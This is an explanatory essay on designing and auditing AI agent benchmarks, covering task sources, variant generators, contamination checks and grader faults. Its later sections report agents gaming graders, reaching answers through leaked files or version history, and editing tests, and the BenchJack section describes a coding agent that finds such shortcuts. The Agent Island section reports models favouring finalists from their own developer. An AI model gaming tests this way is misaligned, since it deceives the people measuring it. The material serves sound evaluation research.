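Experts can write tasks for work that leaves no public record, and they can aim at a chosen level of difficulty. The cost depends heavily on how hard the tasks must be. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of specialist academic knowledge, by offering prizes from a $500,000 fund. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models couldn't answer. About 13,000 of these went to human reviewers, and the final set has 2,500. About one attempt in 28 therefore produced an accepted question, and the prize fund works out to $200 per accepted question, not counting the reviewers' time.

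Research-level problems cost far more. *Scientific American* reported in June 2025 that Epoch AI had gathered 30 mathematicians for a weekend to write problems for FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, and the group wrote ten. Paying this much didn't guarantee that the problems were correct, as Epoch's later repairs and removals showed.

One side effect of paying for questions that models fail is a higher share of faulty questions, because a model will usually be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In an invented example, experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys. The screening model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. The designer keeps the 190 sound questions the model failed and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

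Screening draft questions with models also puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally capable models each solve half of the draft questions, and their successes are independent. If the designer keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the second will still solve about half of them, while the first will have failed them all. A newly released model may then appear to have made progress only because nobody used it for screening. Designers can reduce this effect by using expert judgement or human working time to set difficulty. If they screen with models, they should leave those models out of the ranking or mark their scores.

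An agent task also needs files, tools and a grader, which a specialist in banking or genetics may not know how to build. It therefore makes sense for the specialist to supply the problem, the source files and a description of acceptable results, and for an engineer to turn them into a working environment. A second specialist can then attempt the task without seeing the answer. This adds to the price, but it's often the first check of whether the instructions are clear to someone who didn't write them.

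### Contests between agents

In a contest, the difficulty comes from the opponents, so the designer doesn't need to keep writing harder tasks. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tests agents with a game based on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven AI models play each game under anonymous names. In each of the first five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group and votes on whom to eliminate. The two remaining players then each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. To win, a player therefore has to survive the votes without turning the eliminated players against it.

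Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and ranked them with a Plackett-Luce model, a statistical method for estimating strength from contests with several players. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning a seven-player game is its share of the total skill:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 48% chance of winning. Against six opponents as strong as GPT-5.2, its chance falls to 23%, compared with 14% for a player picked at random. Under this method, a win over strong players raises a model's rating more than a win over weak ones.

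The ratings are only relative. If every model's skill doubled, the formula would give the same chances, so the average rating can't show whether models are improving. A designer can track progress by keeping some old models in the games unchanged and comparing new models with them. Even then, we can't tell from a rating of 5.64 what GPT-5.5 can do outside the game, or whether it is excellent at negotiation or merely better than poor negotiators.

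The ratings may also depend on which other models are playing. When the two finalists came from different developers, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer than models from other developers were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, but small and not statistically significant for Anthropic finalists. The three highest-rated models all came from OpenAI, and the ranking method does not adjust for this preference. Murphy acknowledges that the preference calls the method into question. A pool with fewer OpenAI models might have produced smaller gaps at the top.

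Contests also need many games to produce precise ratings, because only the winner counts and each game gives little information about the other six players. Murphy notes that rewarding more of the players would make the estimates more precise sooner. Some models played more than 250 games, but GPT-5.4 Pro played only one, so its estimated skill could be anywhere between 0.02 and 3.35.

Agent Island has no fixed ceiling, because a stronger model can always beat the current leader. It could still stop distinguishing between the best models if they became equally good. Contamination is also less of a problem than with fixed questions, because opponents react to what a player does. But Murphy published the game records, and later models could learn tactics from them.

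### Tasks written or made harder by AI

AI systems can produce tasks much faster than experts can. *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method in which agents turn existing tasks into harder ones. An agent explores the original task and proposes ways to extend it. It then works through a proposal, building a specific new problem and recording every step. Finally, several checks test whether the recorded steps make sense and whether repeating them gives the same result.

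This can work because writing a hard question may be easier than answering it. In an invented example, the original question asks when a museum opened. The agent looks up the museum's architect, finds the architect's first building and notes the population of the town where that building stands. The new question describes the museum only vaguely and asks for the town's population. The agent that wrote the question only had to follow links, but an agent answering it must first work out which museum it describes.

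Guo and colleagues report that TRACE consistently made tasks more complex on GAIA, a test whose questions call for web browsing and other tools, and that it also worked on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The recorded steps give reviewers more to check than a bare question and answer, but repeating them will reproduce any mistake in the sources used. Adding steps can also change what a task measures. The longer museum question may mostly test patience in searching, even if the original was meant to test reasoning.

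Designing a useful test from scratch appears to be harder for AI than extending an existing one. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Accounts of the trial differ on whether any of the designs was "borderline-useful", but METR could not adopt even a borderline-useful test unchanged. In another of METR's tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that an AI system that reviews proposed tasks could have the same weakness in judgement.

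OpenAI's internal figures are another reason for caution about letting agents build tasks. Its agents succeeded in 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology outlet iXBT. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI's researchers chose which work to hand over, so the two kinds of task may differ in difficulty as well as in type.

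For now, AI is better suited to producing candidate tasks than to deciding what a test should contain. A designer can ask for 200 harder versions of existing tasks and have experts choose the 20 worth keeping. This saves money only if reviewing ten candidates takes less time than writing one good task. If one of the ranked models wrote the tasks, the comparison may also be unfair, because that model may do better on questions written in its own style. Evaluators can check for this by using models from several developers and recording which model wrote each task.

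### Specifying a batch and choosing a mix

A designer who collects whatever tasks are available will get a different test each time. Writing a specification before looking for tasks prevents this. The specification should list the skills the test covers, the levels of difficulty, and the number of tasks for each combination of skill and difficulty. It should also set the time or token budget and the kind of grader.

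The difficulty levels need to extend above and below the current agents' ability. Lee explains that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Test designers can define difficulty by how long skilled people take or by how often a fixed group of older agents succeeds. The second method is cheaper, but it gives little information about the difficulty of tasks that all the older agents fail.

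In this invented specification, a coding test covers three skills: finding a fault, adding a feature and making a program faster. It has four levels of difficulty, for work that takes a skilled person less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Each batch has five tasks for each of the 12 combinations of skill and difficulty, or 60 in total. This keeps any one skill or level from making up most of the batch, but five tasks are too few to report a score for each combination, since a single task is worth 20 points.

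Without such limits, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in ability. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. It scores 60% on a batch with equal numbers of each, but 52% if the next batch is 30% easy and 70% hard.

The designer can fill the specification from the cheapest suitable source first. Recent real-world material should supply as many tasks as possible, because it is new, realistic and often comes with a way to check the result. In the invented coding test, it would probably provide plenty of short repairs but few tasks that take more than four hours. Experts should write the missing long tasks, along with any tasks that need human grading. AI-written tasks can fill further gaps once a person has checked the answer and confirmed that the task still tests the intended skill. Contest results belong in a separate score, since a rating that depends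 on the opponents can't be averaged with a percentage of tasks solved.

Each source should also supply roughly the same share of tasks in every batch, because expert-written and collected tasks may differ in ways that the difficulty levels don't capture. If a month's collection yields too few of the longest tasks, the designer should delay the batch or commission more of them rather than fill the gap with short repairs.

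## Generating variants of a task

Writing every task in a batch by hand is slow. A designer who has one good task can instead write a task generator, a program that produces variants of it. Variants are changed copies meant to test the same ability. Once the generator works, each new variant takes almost no effort to produce. But a change can make a variant test a different ability, and five variants of one task give less information than five unrelated tasks.

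### Building a generator

Take again the invented online shop whose program charges twice for delivery when an order holds exactly ten items. A generator for this kind of task could take four steps to build:

1. The designer states the ability, which here is finding and repairing a mistake at the boundary between two rules in unfamiliar code.
2. The designer lists what may change. The limit can be any number from 5 to 50, the shop can become a library or a hotel, and the faulty rule can sit in any of the 60 files. Up to six other files can mention delivery without having anything to do with the fault.
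3. The program starts with correct code, records the right charges for a set of test orders, and only then inserts the mistake. It therefore has the answer before any agent sees the task.
4. The designer runs a few reference agents on a sample of variants and drops any settings that push their success rate outside a chosen range, such as 30% to 70%.

A seed, a number that fixes all of a task generator's random choices, lets anyone recreate a variant exactly. *AgentLTL* (2026), a test of whether agents follow set procedures, identifies each task by its template, seed and difficulty. Its generator writes the chosen numbers into the instructions, then carries out the procedure to get the answer and the correct sequence of tool calls. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) generates linear programming problems, which involve finding the best plan under a set of limits. It attaches a mathematical proof to each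 answer, so graders don't have to trust a separate solving program.

Adding distractors is one way to set a task's difficulty. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) generates small websites for agents to search. The generator first creates the item the agent must find, such as a product or an email. It then adds near misses that look right in a list of results but differ from the target in a detail given only on their own pages. Adding more near misses requires the agent to do more careful checking but doesn't change the correct answer.

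Agents can also fail a solvable variant for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates household tasks for several agents in a simulated home, where each agent knows something the others don't. The test is meant to show whether agents act on what their partners know. Before accepting a task, the team runs it with all the private information revealed to every agent. If the agents still fail, the cause must be something else, such as navigation or handling objects, so the team rejects the task.

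### MAADBench and WeightBench

In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates escape rooms for teams of AI agents. They wanted a supply of new records of agents' runs for testing software that detects agents' mistakes, but the rooms also test the agents themselves.

The generator assembles each puzzle from a clue, an instrument (clock, compass, thermometer or scale), a starting reading and a unit. The agents solve the clue, convert the result to the instrument's unit and add it to the reading. In one room, the clue is a pair of short programs that produce 16, and the rules add 1,000,000. The thermometer starts at 88 degrees, so the correct new reading is 88 + 16 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,104. The generator does the same sum, so nobody has to grade the room by hand. It also adds fake clues and broken instruments, such as a thermometer that reads −218 degrees in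 a comfortable room.

At the top level, Extreme, the puzzles depend on one another. Solving one unlocks some instruments and locks others, and a wrong order can leave the room unsolvable. The program generates a pattern of locks, tries all 24 possible orders, and keeps the pattern only if at least one order works and enough others lead to dead ends. Of the 202,500 possible patterns, 2,376 meet these conditions.

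Even with these checks, the levels don't form a simple scale. Three of the five models solved a larger share of Extreme rooms than of Hard ones:

| Model | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Extreme rooms have four puzzles instead of three, but the setting for fake clues and items drops from five to three. They also test planning, which the lower levels don't. The two GPT models chose the wrong next puzzle about a third of the time, and the other models did so at most about 5% of the time. Each level has only 50 different rooms, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. A designer who wants a usable scale should change one setting at a time and check that scores fall at each step.

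WeightBench tests whether agents can read and edit a neural network through its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, regenerate the networks from new seeds and then rearrange them internally. A rearranged network computes exactly the same results, but an agent that has memorised where a fault sits will look in the wrong place. Difficulty follows a formula:

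v(L) = v₀ · g^L

Here L is the level, v is whatever quantity makes the task harder, v₀ is its base value and g is the growth factor. In one task, the agent has to find neurons that can never become active, and v is the number of layers it must trace. Level 1 has 3 layers and level 2 has 9, so v₀ = 1 and g = 3. Level 3 would have 27, but the benchmark currently stops at 24.

Tripling the layers doesn't necessarily make the task three times as hard, because an agent that writes a correct program for tracing 3 layers may be able to run it on 9. Marasini and colleagues report results only for the default level and seed 0, so they haven't yet shown how scores change with either. They checked that 39 of the 42 tasks have a good enough reference solution, but only at the default level. To test the design, they would need to run the same agents at several levels and with several seeds. If the design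 works, scores should fall as the level rises and stay about the same across seeds.

### Changes that alter the ability tested

Two versions of a program can do the same thing but require different skills of an agent. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 16 security puzzles into a family of 24 versions, including the original. In these puzzles, the agent must recover a secret text by exploiting a weakness in a program. The same attack works on every version in a family, and the team ran 13 model configurations on all of them.

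Agents solved 96.1% of the versions with new names and extra comments, 88.5% of those with useless loops added, and 64.0% of those with loops, conditions, functions and comments all added. They solved 28.4% of the versions put through an obfuscator, a tool that renames everything, encrypts the text in the program and compresses the code. An agent has to unpack obfuscated code before it can look for the weakness, and some agents wrote their own programs to try to do this. A security evaluator may well want to measure unpacking, but a low score on these versions doesn't show that the agent failed to understand the original weakness.

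Tests of web agents show a similar split. In *StressWeb* (2026), the average pass rate was 54.3% on unchanged websites, 49.8% with visual noise and 43.0% with pop-up windows. It fell to 26.2% when the researchers changed the rules of interaction to break common conventions. The researchers conclude that agents rely on learned habits instead of watching how the site responds. However, the changed rules test whether an agent can adapt to a strange interface, so someone who only wants to know whether it can book a ticket should report that result separately.

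If designers are unsure whether a change alters what a task tests, they can give both versions to people who have the ability being tested, or to agents that can't have seen the original. If those people or agents do about equally well on both versions, the task probably still tests the same ability.

### Comparing scores on original and changed tasks

Changing the tasks became a common way to check for memorisation in tests of school mathematics. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in word problems while keeping their structure. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports score drops of up to 10% in this line of work. GSM1k, also from 2024, used newly written problems in the style of an older test. Researchers have since applied the idea to agents, whose tasks include an environment that can also be changed.

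In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug repairs. They reworded the problem report, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. For example, "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They kept a reordered or rewritten copy only if it still had the bug and everything that had worked before still worked.

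With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points when used alone. Rewording the report lowered them by at most 2.0 points.

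Familiar names may have helped the models remember these projects, but names also carry meaning. "Query" describes what a piece of code does, and "Ledger" could mislead even an agent that had never seen the project. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This fits the memory explanation, but the check is weak. The changes had cut the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter. The same cut here would have meant 14 or 15 solved tasks instead of 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

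Mahmud and colleagues made milder changes, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, adding code that never runs and replacing variable names with synonyms. They tested four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from two benchmarks, which gave 16 combinations. The largest average drop was 6.7 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in six combinations, compared with about one expected by chance. Three tasks accounted for roughly two-thirds of the largest drop, so even that result doesn't show a general weakness.

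Some agents also noticed the changes. One found them in the project's version history and undid them before starting its repair. A designer should remove such traces, or the agent will work on the original task.

Because a single failure on a changed task may be chance, Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 variants. They explain why this is better than running a few variants several times each. Suppose an evaluator can afford R runs on changed copies of a task and makes K runs per variant. The variance of the average score is:

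variance = (Kσ² + ν) / R

σ² is how much the chance of success differs between variants, and ν is the average run-to-run variance on a single variant. The formula gives the smallest variance when K is 1, because every run then samples a new variant as well as a new attempt. In an invented case, variants have an average success rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.21. Twenty runs on 20 variants give a standard error of 11 points. Twenty runs on four variants give 14.

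Evaluators should choose the changes before scoring, as Angulo and colleagues advise. Average scores on Honarvar and colleagues' versions ranged from 22.9% to over 96%, so an evaluator who chose among them after seeing the scores could make the same agents look robust or fragile. The plan should list the allowed changes, the number of variants and runs, and the method for calculating intervals. The evaluator then runs the original and the variants with the same model, harness and budget, and reports both scores and their difference, with intervals. Angulo and colleagues treat a difference within chance variation as no evidence of distributional contamination, in which an agent relies on a familiar pattern. A larger difference is evidence of such contamination but not proof, because the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

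An average can hide large differences between versions of a task. *OpenApps* (2025) applies eight variations in content and appearance to the same set of apps and finds that success rates can differ considerably among the resulting versions. It also compares the spread of results within one version to the spread across all versions. Repeated runs on one version would miss the differences between versions, which users will encounter when an app changes.

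### The effective number of tasks

Variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, because an agent that can't solve one often can't solve the others. A large set of variants therefore gives less information about an agent's general ability than its size suggests. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each template has m variants and r is the correlation between results within a template, then:

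design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective number of tasks = number of results / design effect

The correlation between results from the same template is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. In an invented example, a designer has 40 templates with five variants each, and the correlation is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 200 results give as much information as about 59 independent tasks. For a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, compared with 7 if the evaluator treated the results as independent.

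Adding more variants of each template hardly helps. With 20 variants of each of the 40 templates, the designer would have 800 results, but they would be worth only about 65 independent ones. No number of variants could raise this effective number above 67, which is 40 divided by the correlation of 0.6. Doubling the templates to 80 and keeping five variants of each would raise it to about 118.

Ma and colleagues calculate that there are up to 10³⁷ possible rooms and wrongly conclude that each run record is a statistically independent problem, an error this calculation guards against. (Their count assumes that all four puzzles in an Extreme room use a clock, the instrument with the most settings. These rooms have one of each instrument, which brings the number below 10³⁰.) So many possible rooms make exact repeats unlikely, but the rooms share the same puzzle structure, and all the mathematics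 clues come from the same 1,319 questions. The 5,200 published records also come from only 200 rooms, each run 26 times with different models and settings.

The correlation matters less when measuring the difference between original and changed tasks. A hard template is hard in both versions, so much of its effect cancels out, as it does when two agents attempt the same tasks. But Mahmud and colleagues' intervals apply only to the 54 tasks they used. A claim about software repair in general would need more tasks, however many variants each one had.

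### Agents that learn the generator

New seeds stop an agent from memorising answers, but they don't stop a developer from running a public generator a million times and training on the results. The agent could then learn patterns in the generator's tasks. In the delivery example, it might learn that the fault is always in the second of two rules, and score well without being able to find boundary mistakes anywhere else. *A²utoLPBench* points out that evaluators can always draw tasks from unused seeds, which protects against leaked answers but not against an agent that has learned the generator's patterns.

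One response is to separate the training tasks from the test more strictly. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which generates problems in scientific discovery, uses different secret keys for training, development and final tasks, and its developers never distribute the final key. It also excludes famous puzzles that models are likely to know. The final tasks come from the same generators as the training tasks, though, so an agent could learn their general form. The developers also tuned the hardest tier after trying one model on the final tasks, which may put that model at a disadvantage.

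A designer can go further by withholding whole templates, for example publishing 30 of 40 and keeping ten private. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a method for training agents, similarly keeps each family of environments entirely in training or entirely in testing, because tasks in the same environment share a database and tools. If an agent does much better on the public templates than on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the public templates. With ten private templates, the comparison will detect only a large gap.

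Learning a generator's patterns may not always undermine the test. If an agent learns every arithmetic procedure a generator's problems require, it has arguably learned the ability the test was meant to measure. This argument is weaker for software repair, where the generator inserts only the kinds of mistakes its designer thought of.

A generator can also produce harder tasks as agents improve. In EnactToM, an AI agent writes new tasks after seeing examples, most of which current models have failed (80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard set). Gemini-Pro's average success rate was 39.2% on the standard tasks used for comparison but only 6.7% on the hard ones, and none of the seven models solved any hard task in all three attempts. But when Juneja and colleagues asked Gemini-Pro directly what its partners knew, its accuracy was higher on the hard tasks (63.3%) than on the standard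 ones (27.5%), so the sets evidently differ in more than overall difficulty. GPT-5.4 was one of the models whose failures guided the generator, which may have lowered its score of 3.3% on the hard set.

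## Checking that a pass means the task was done

Wherever a task comes from, its grader may fail correct work or pass work that doesn't solve the task. Designers can catch many of these faults before release by testing the grader on answers they know are right or wrong. Other faults appear only when a capable agent attempts the task, so designers have to keep checking during and after the runs.

### Trial submissions before release

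Before releasing the invented online-shop task, in which ten-item orders incur two delivery charges, the designer would make at least four trial submissions:

| Trial submission | Right result | Likely fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's own repair | Pass | The environment or the grader doesn't work |
| No change at all | Fail | The hidden tests don't detect the mistake |
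| A wrong repair that makes delivery free for ten-item orders | Fail | The tests check too little |
| A correct repair written in a different way, such as merging the two rules into one | Pass | The tests demand one particular solution |

The designer also has to check that the instructions state everything the grader requires. In the shop task they don't, because two delivery rules both apply to an order of ten items, and an agent can remove the overlap by changing either rule. If the rules have different rates, a ten-item order will cost more under one repair than under the other. Hidden tests that accept only one price would fail an agent that reasonably made the other repair. The instructions should give the correct price, or the tests should accept either price. A reviewer who didn't write the task is more likely to notice this gap, because the author already knows which price is right.

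After a trial with several agents, people should read every task that all of the agents failed. Some will just be hard, but others will have a wrong answer key or a missing file.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building tests. The checklist has three parts. The first, on task validity, requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, on outcome validity, requires that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has done the task. The third covers reporting, where designers should estimate the effect of any fault they can't remove.

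Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. One of them, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, and the grader checks only that the agent has left the booking records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent running GPT-4o scored 35%. A trial with an empty submission would have exposed the fault.

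An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without solving anything, because it could access the benchmark's test files. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors. Its grader varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout, which raised the share of code marked correct by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, changes to websites since its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, so the leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low there.

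The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. For one kind of attack, the grader counted evidence of an attempt as success, which inflated results by 32.5 points. During practice runs, the team also noticed that agents passed one type of task suspiciously often. The agents could trigger the success signal without carrying out the attack, and fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

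A benchmark's total on the checklist is a poor guide to how trustworthy its scores are. Zhu and colleagues gave one point for each item satisfied, so a single fault that lets an agent score 100% lowers the total no more than a minor omission does. The individual items are more useful because the designer can use each one to decide what to test.

### Audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Audits of three prominent benchmarks found high rates of faulty tasks, but their headline percentages have different denominators:

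| Benchmark | Tasks in the set | Tasks that got a close review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that one model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | About 30% of the 731 broken, by OpenAI's estimate |
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review of all tiers | Errors addressed in 42% of the 350 |

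SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 audit in which OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a detail that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one task's tests rejected any repair that lacked a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in a task that described one bug but tested for three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

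The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't include the other 362.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and agents' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Both percentages treat the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although nobody reviewed them as closely.

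Agents can pass some broken tasks. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no model could have exceeded 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. An agent may also pass an unfair task by guessing the missing requirement or finding the original fix.

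Epoch AI's estimate of FrontierMath's error rate rose sharply after further review. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release, and second reviews of a random sample led Epoch AI to estimate that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, which systems-analysis.ru breaks down into 135 corrected and 12 removed. The later count may include less serious errors than the first, but much of the increase probably comes from better detection. Even with a random sample, an estimate will be too low if the reviewers overlook mistakes.

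The corrections raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements. This suggests that most of the errors had made the grader reject correct answers, and that they had affected the models similarly.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

A designer with limited time will naturally start by checking the tasks that agents fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This works well for finding unfair tasks but gives a poor estimate of how many tasks are faulty. It also misses graders that accept bad work, because agents tend to pass those tasks.

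In a hypothetical test of 500 tasks, 400 have sound graders, 50 have graders that reject all correct work, and 50 have graders that accept anything. An agent solves 80% of the sound tasks. It passes those 320 and the 50 with graders that accept anything, for a score of 74%. An audit of the 130 tasks it failed finds the 50 with graders that reject correct work, but none of the 50 with graders that accept anything, because the agent passed them all. Of the audited tasks, 38% are faulty, compared with 20% of the whole test.

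Repairing only what this audit finds would turn an underestimate of the agent's ability into an overestimate. If the agent then solves 80% of the 50 repaired tasks, its score rises from 74% to 82%.

To avoid this, the designer can audit every failure and a random sample of the passes. Suppose the designer reviews 74 of the 370 passed tasks, or one in five, and finds 10 with lax graders. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 50 such tasks among all the passes. Adding the 50 unfair tasks gives 100 faulty tasks out of 500, or 20%. An estimate from a real sample wouldn't match the true rate exactly, but it would at least include both kinds of fault.

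Lax graders can change a ranking even when they are uncommon. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes, and weak tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Faulty tasks also matter more as agents' scores rise. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the graders for 5 of them reject every correct answer. If an agent scores 40%, those 5 tasks account for 8% of its 60 failures. If an agent scores 93%, they account for 71% of its 7 failures. A better agent that solves every sound task will score 95%, only two points higher, even though it has eliminated all the genuine failures.

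To score above 95% on this test, an agent would have to meet requirements that the instructions don't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the grading tests required a setting that the instructions never named, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's later release notes. When scores on a faulty test are already high, an agent may therefore gain more from having seen the material in training than from being better at the work.

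### BenchJack's search for shortcuts

Trial submissions written by a designer cover only the mistakes and tricks that the designer thinks of. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search for other ways of scoring well without doing the tasks. The agent studies how its work reaches the grader, looks for eight known kinds of flaw, and then builds a demonstration that must run under the benchmark's normal conditions. The team also published a 30-question checklist that designers can use to look for the same flaws themselves.

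BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that one method didn't work on all of them. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger. The most damaging ones came from running the grader in the same environment as the agent, or from trusting results that the agent could change.

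Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The first round of repairs blocked almost all the original shortcuts, but BenchJack soon found new ones. After that round, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. These four had better isolation and more predictable grading from the start, and up to three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% in each. It reached zero in two of them, OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. Where the agent and grader shared an environment, patching the code wasn't enough and the design had to change.

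Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so a result of zero means that this agent found no further shortcuts, though a stronger agent might. Resistance to shortcuts also doesn't show that a grader accepts correct work, and the broken websites that Zhu and colleagues found in OSWorld are a separate problem. BenchJack doesn't measure how often the agents on a leaderboard took the shortcuts it found, so that information has to come from records of their runs.

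### Obtaining an answer and influencing the grader

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. This includes acquired contamination, which CAISI calls solution contamination, and grader gaming, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.

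Angulo and colleagues separate the two by asking whether an action changes what the agent knows about the answer or how the grader treats an answer already given. The two need different remedies. If an agent finds the official repair online, the code it submits may be perfectly good, and no improvement to the grader would reveal where it came from. Cutting off internet access wouldn't stop an agent from interfering with the tests, since it may do that without knowing anything about the repair.

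CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare. The figures below are the shares of run records in which an agent passed by cheating:

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of records (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security puzzles | Obtaining the answer | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Obtaining the answer | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Influencing the grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Influencing the grader | 4.8% |

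People confirmed every case in the table, but the tool may have missed others. The averages also hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, or 1% of its 498 runs. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. CAISI tested 14 models on Cybench, and every model tried at least once to guess a puzzle's secret text without solving the puzzle. None succeeded. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores those files before scoring. This stopped the attempts in CAISI's records, although BenchJack later found a way around it.

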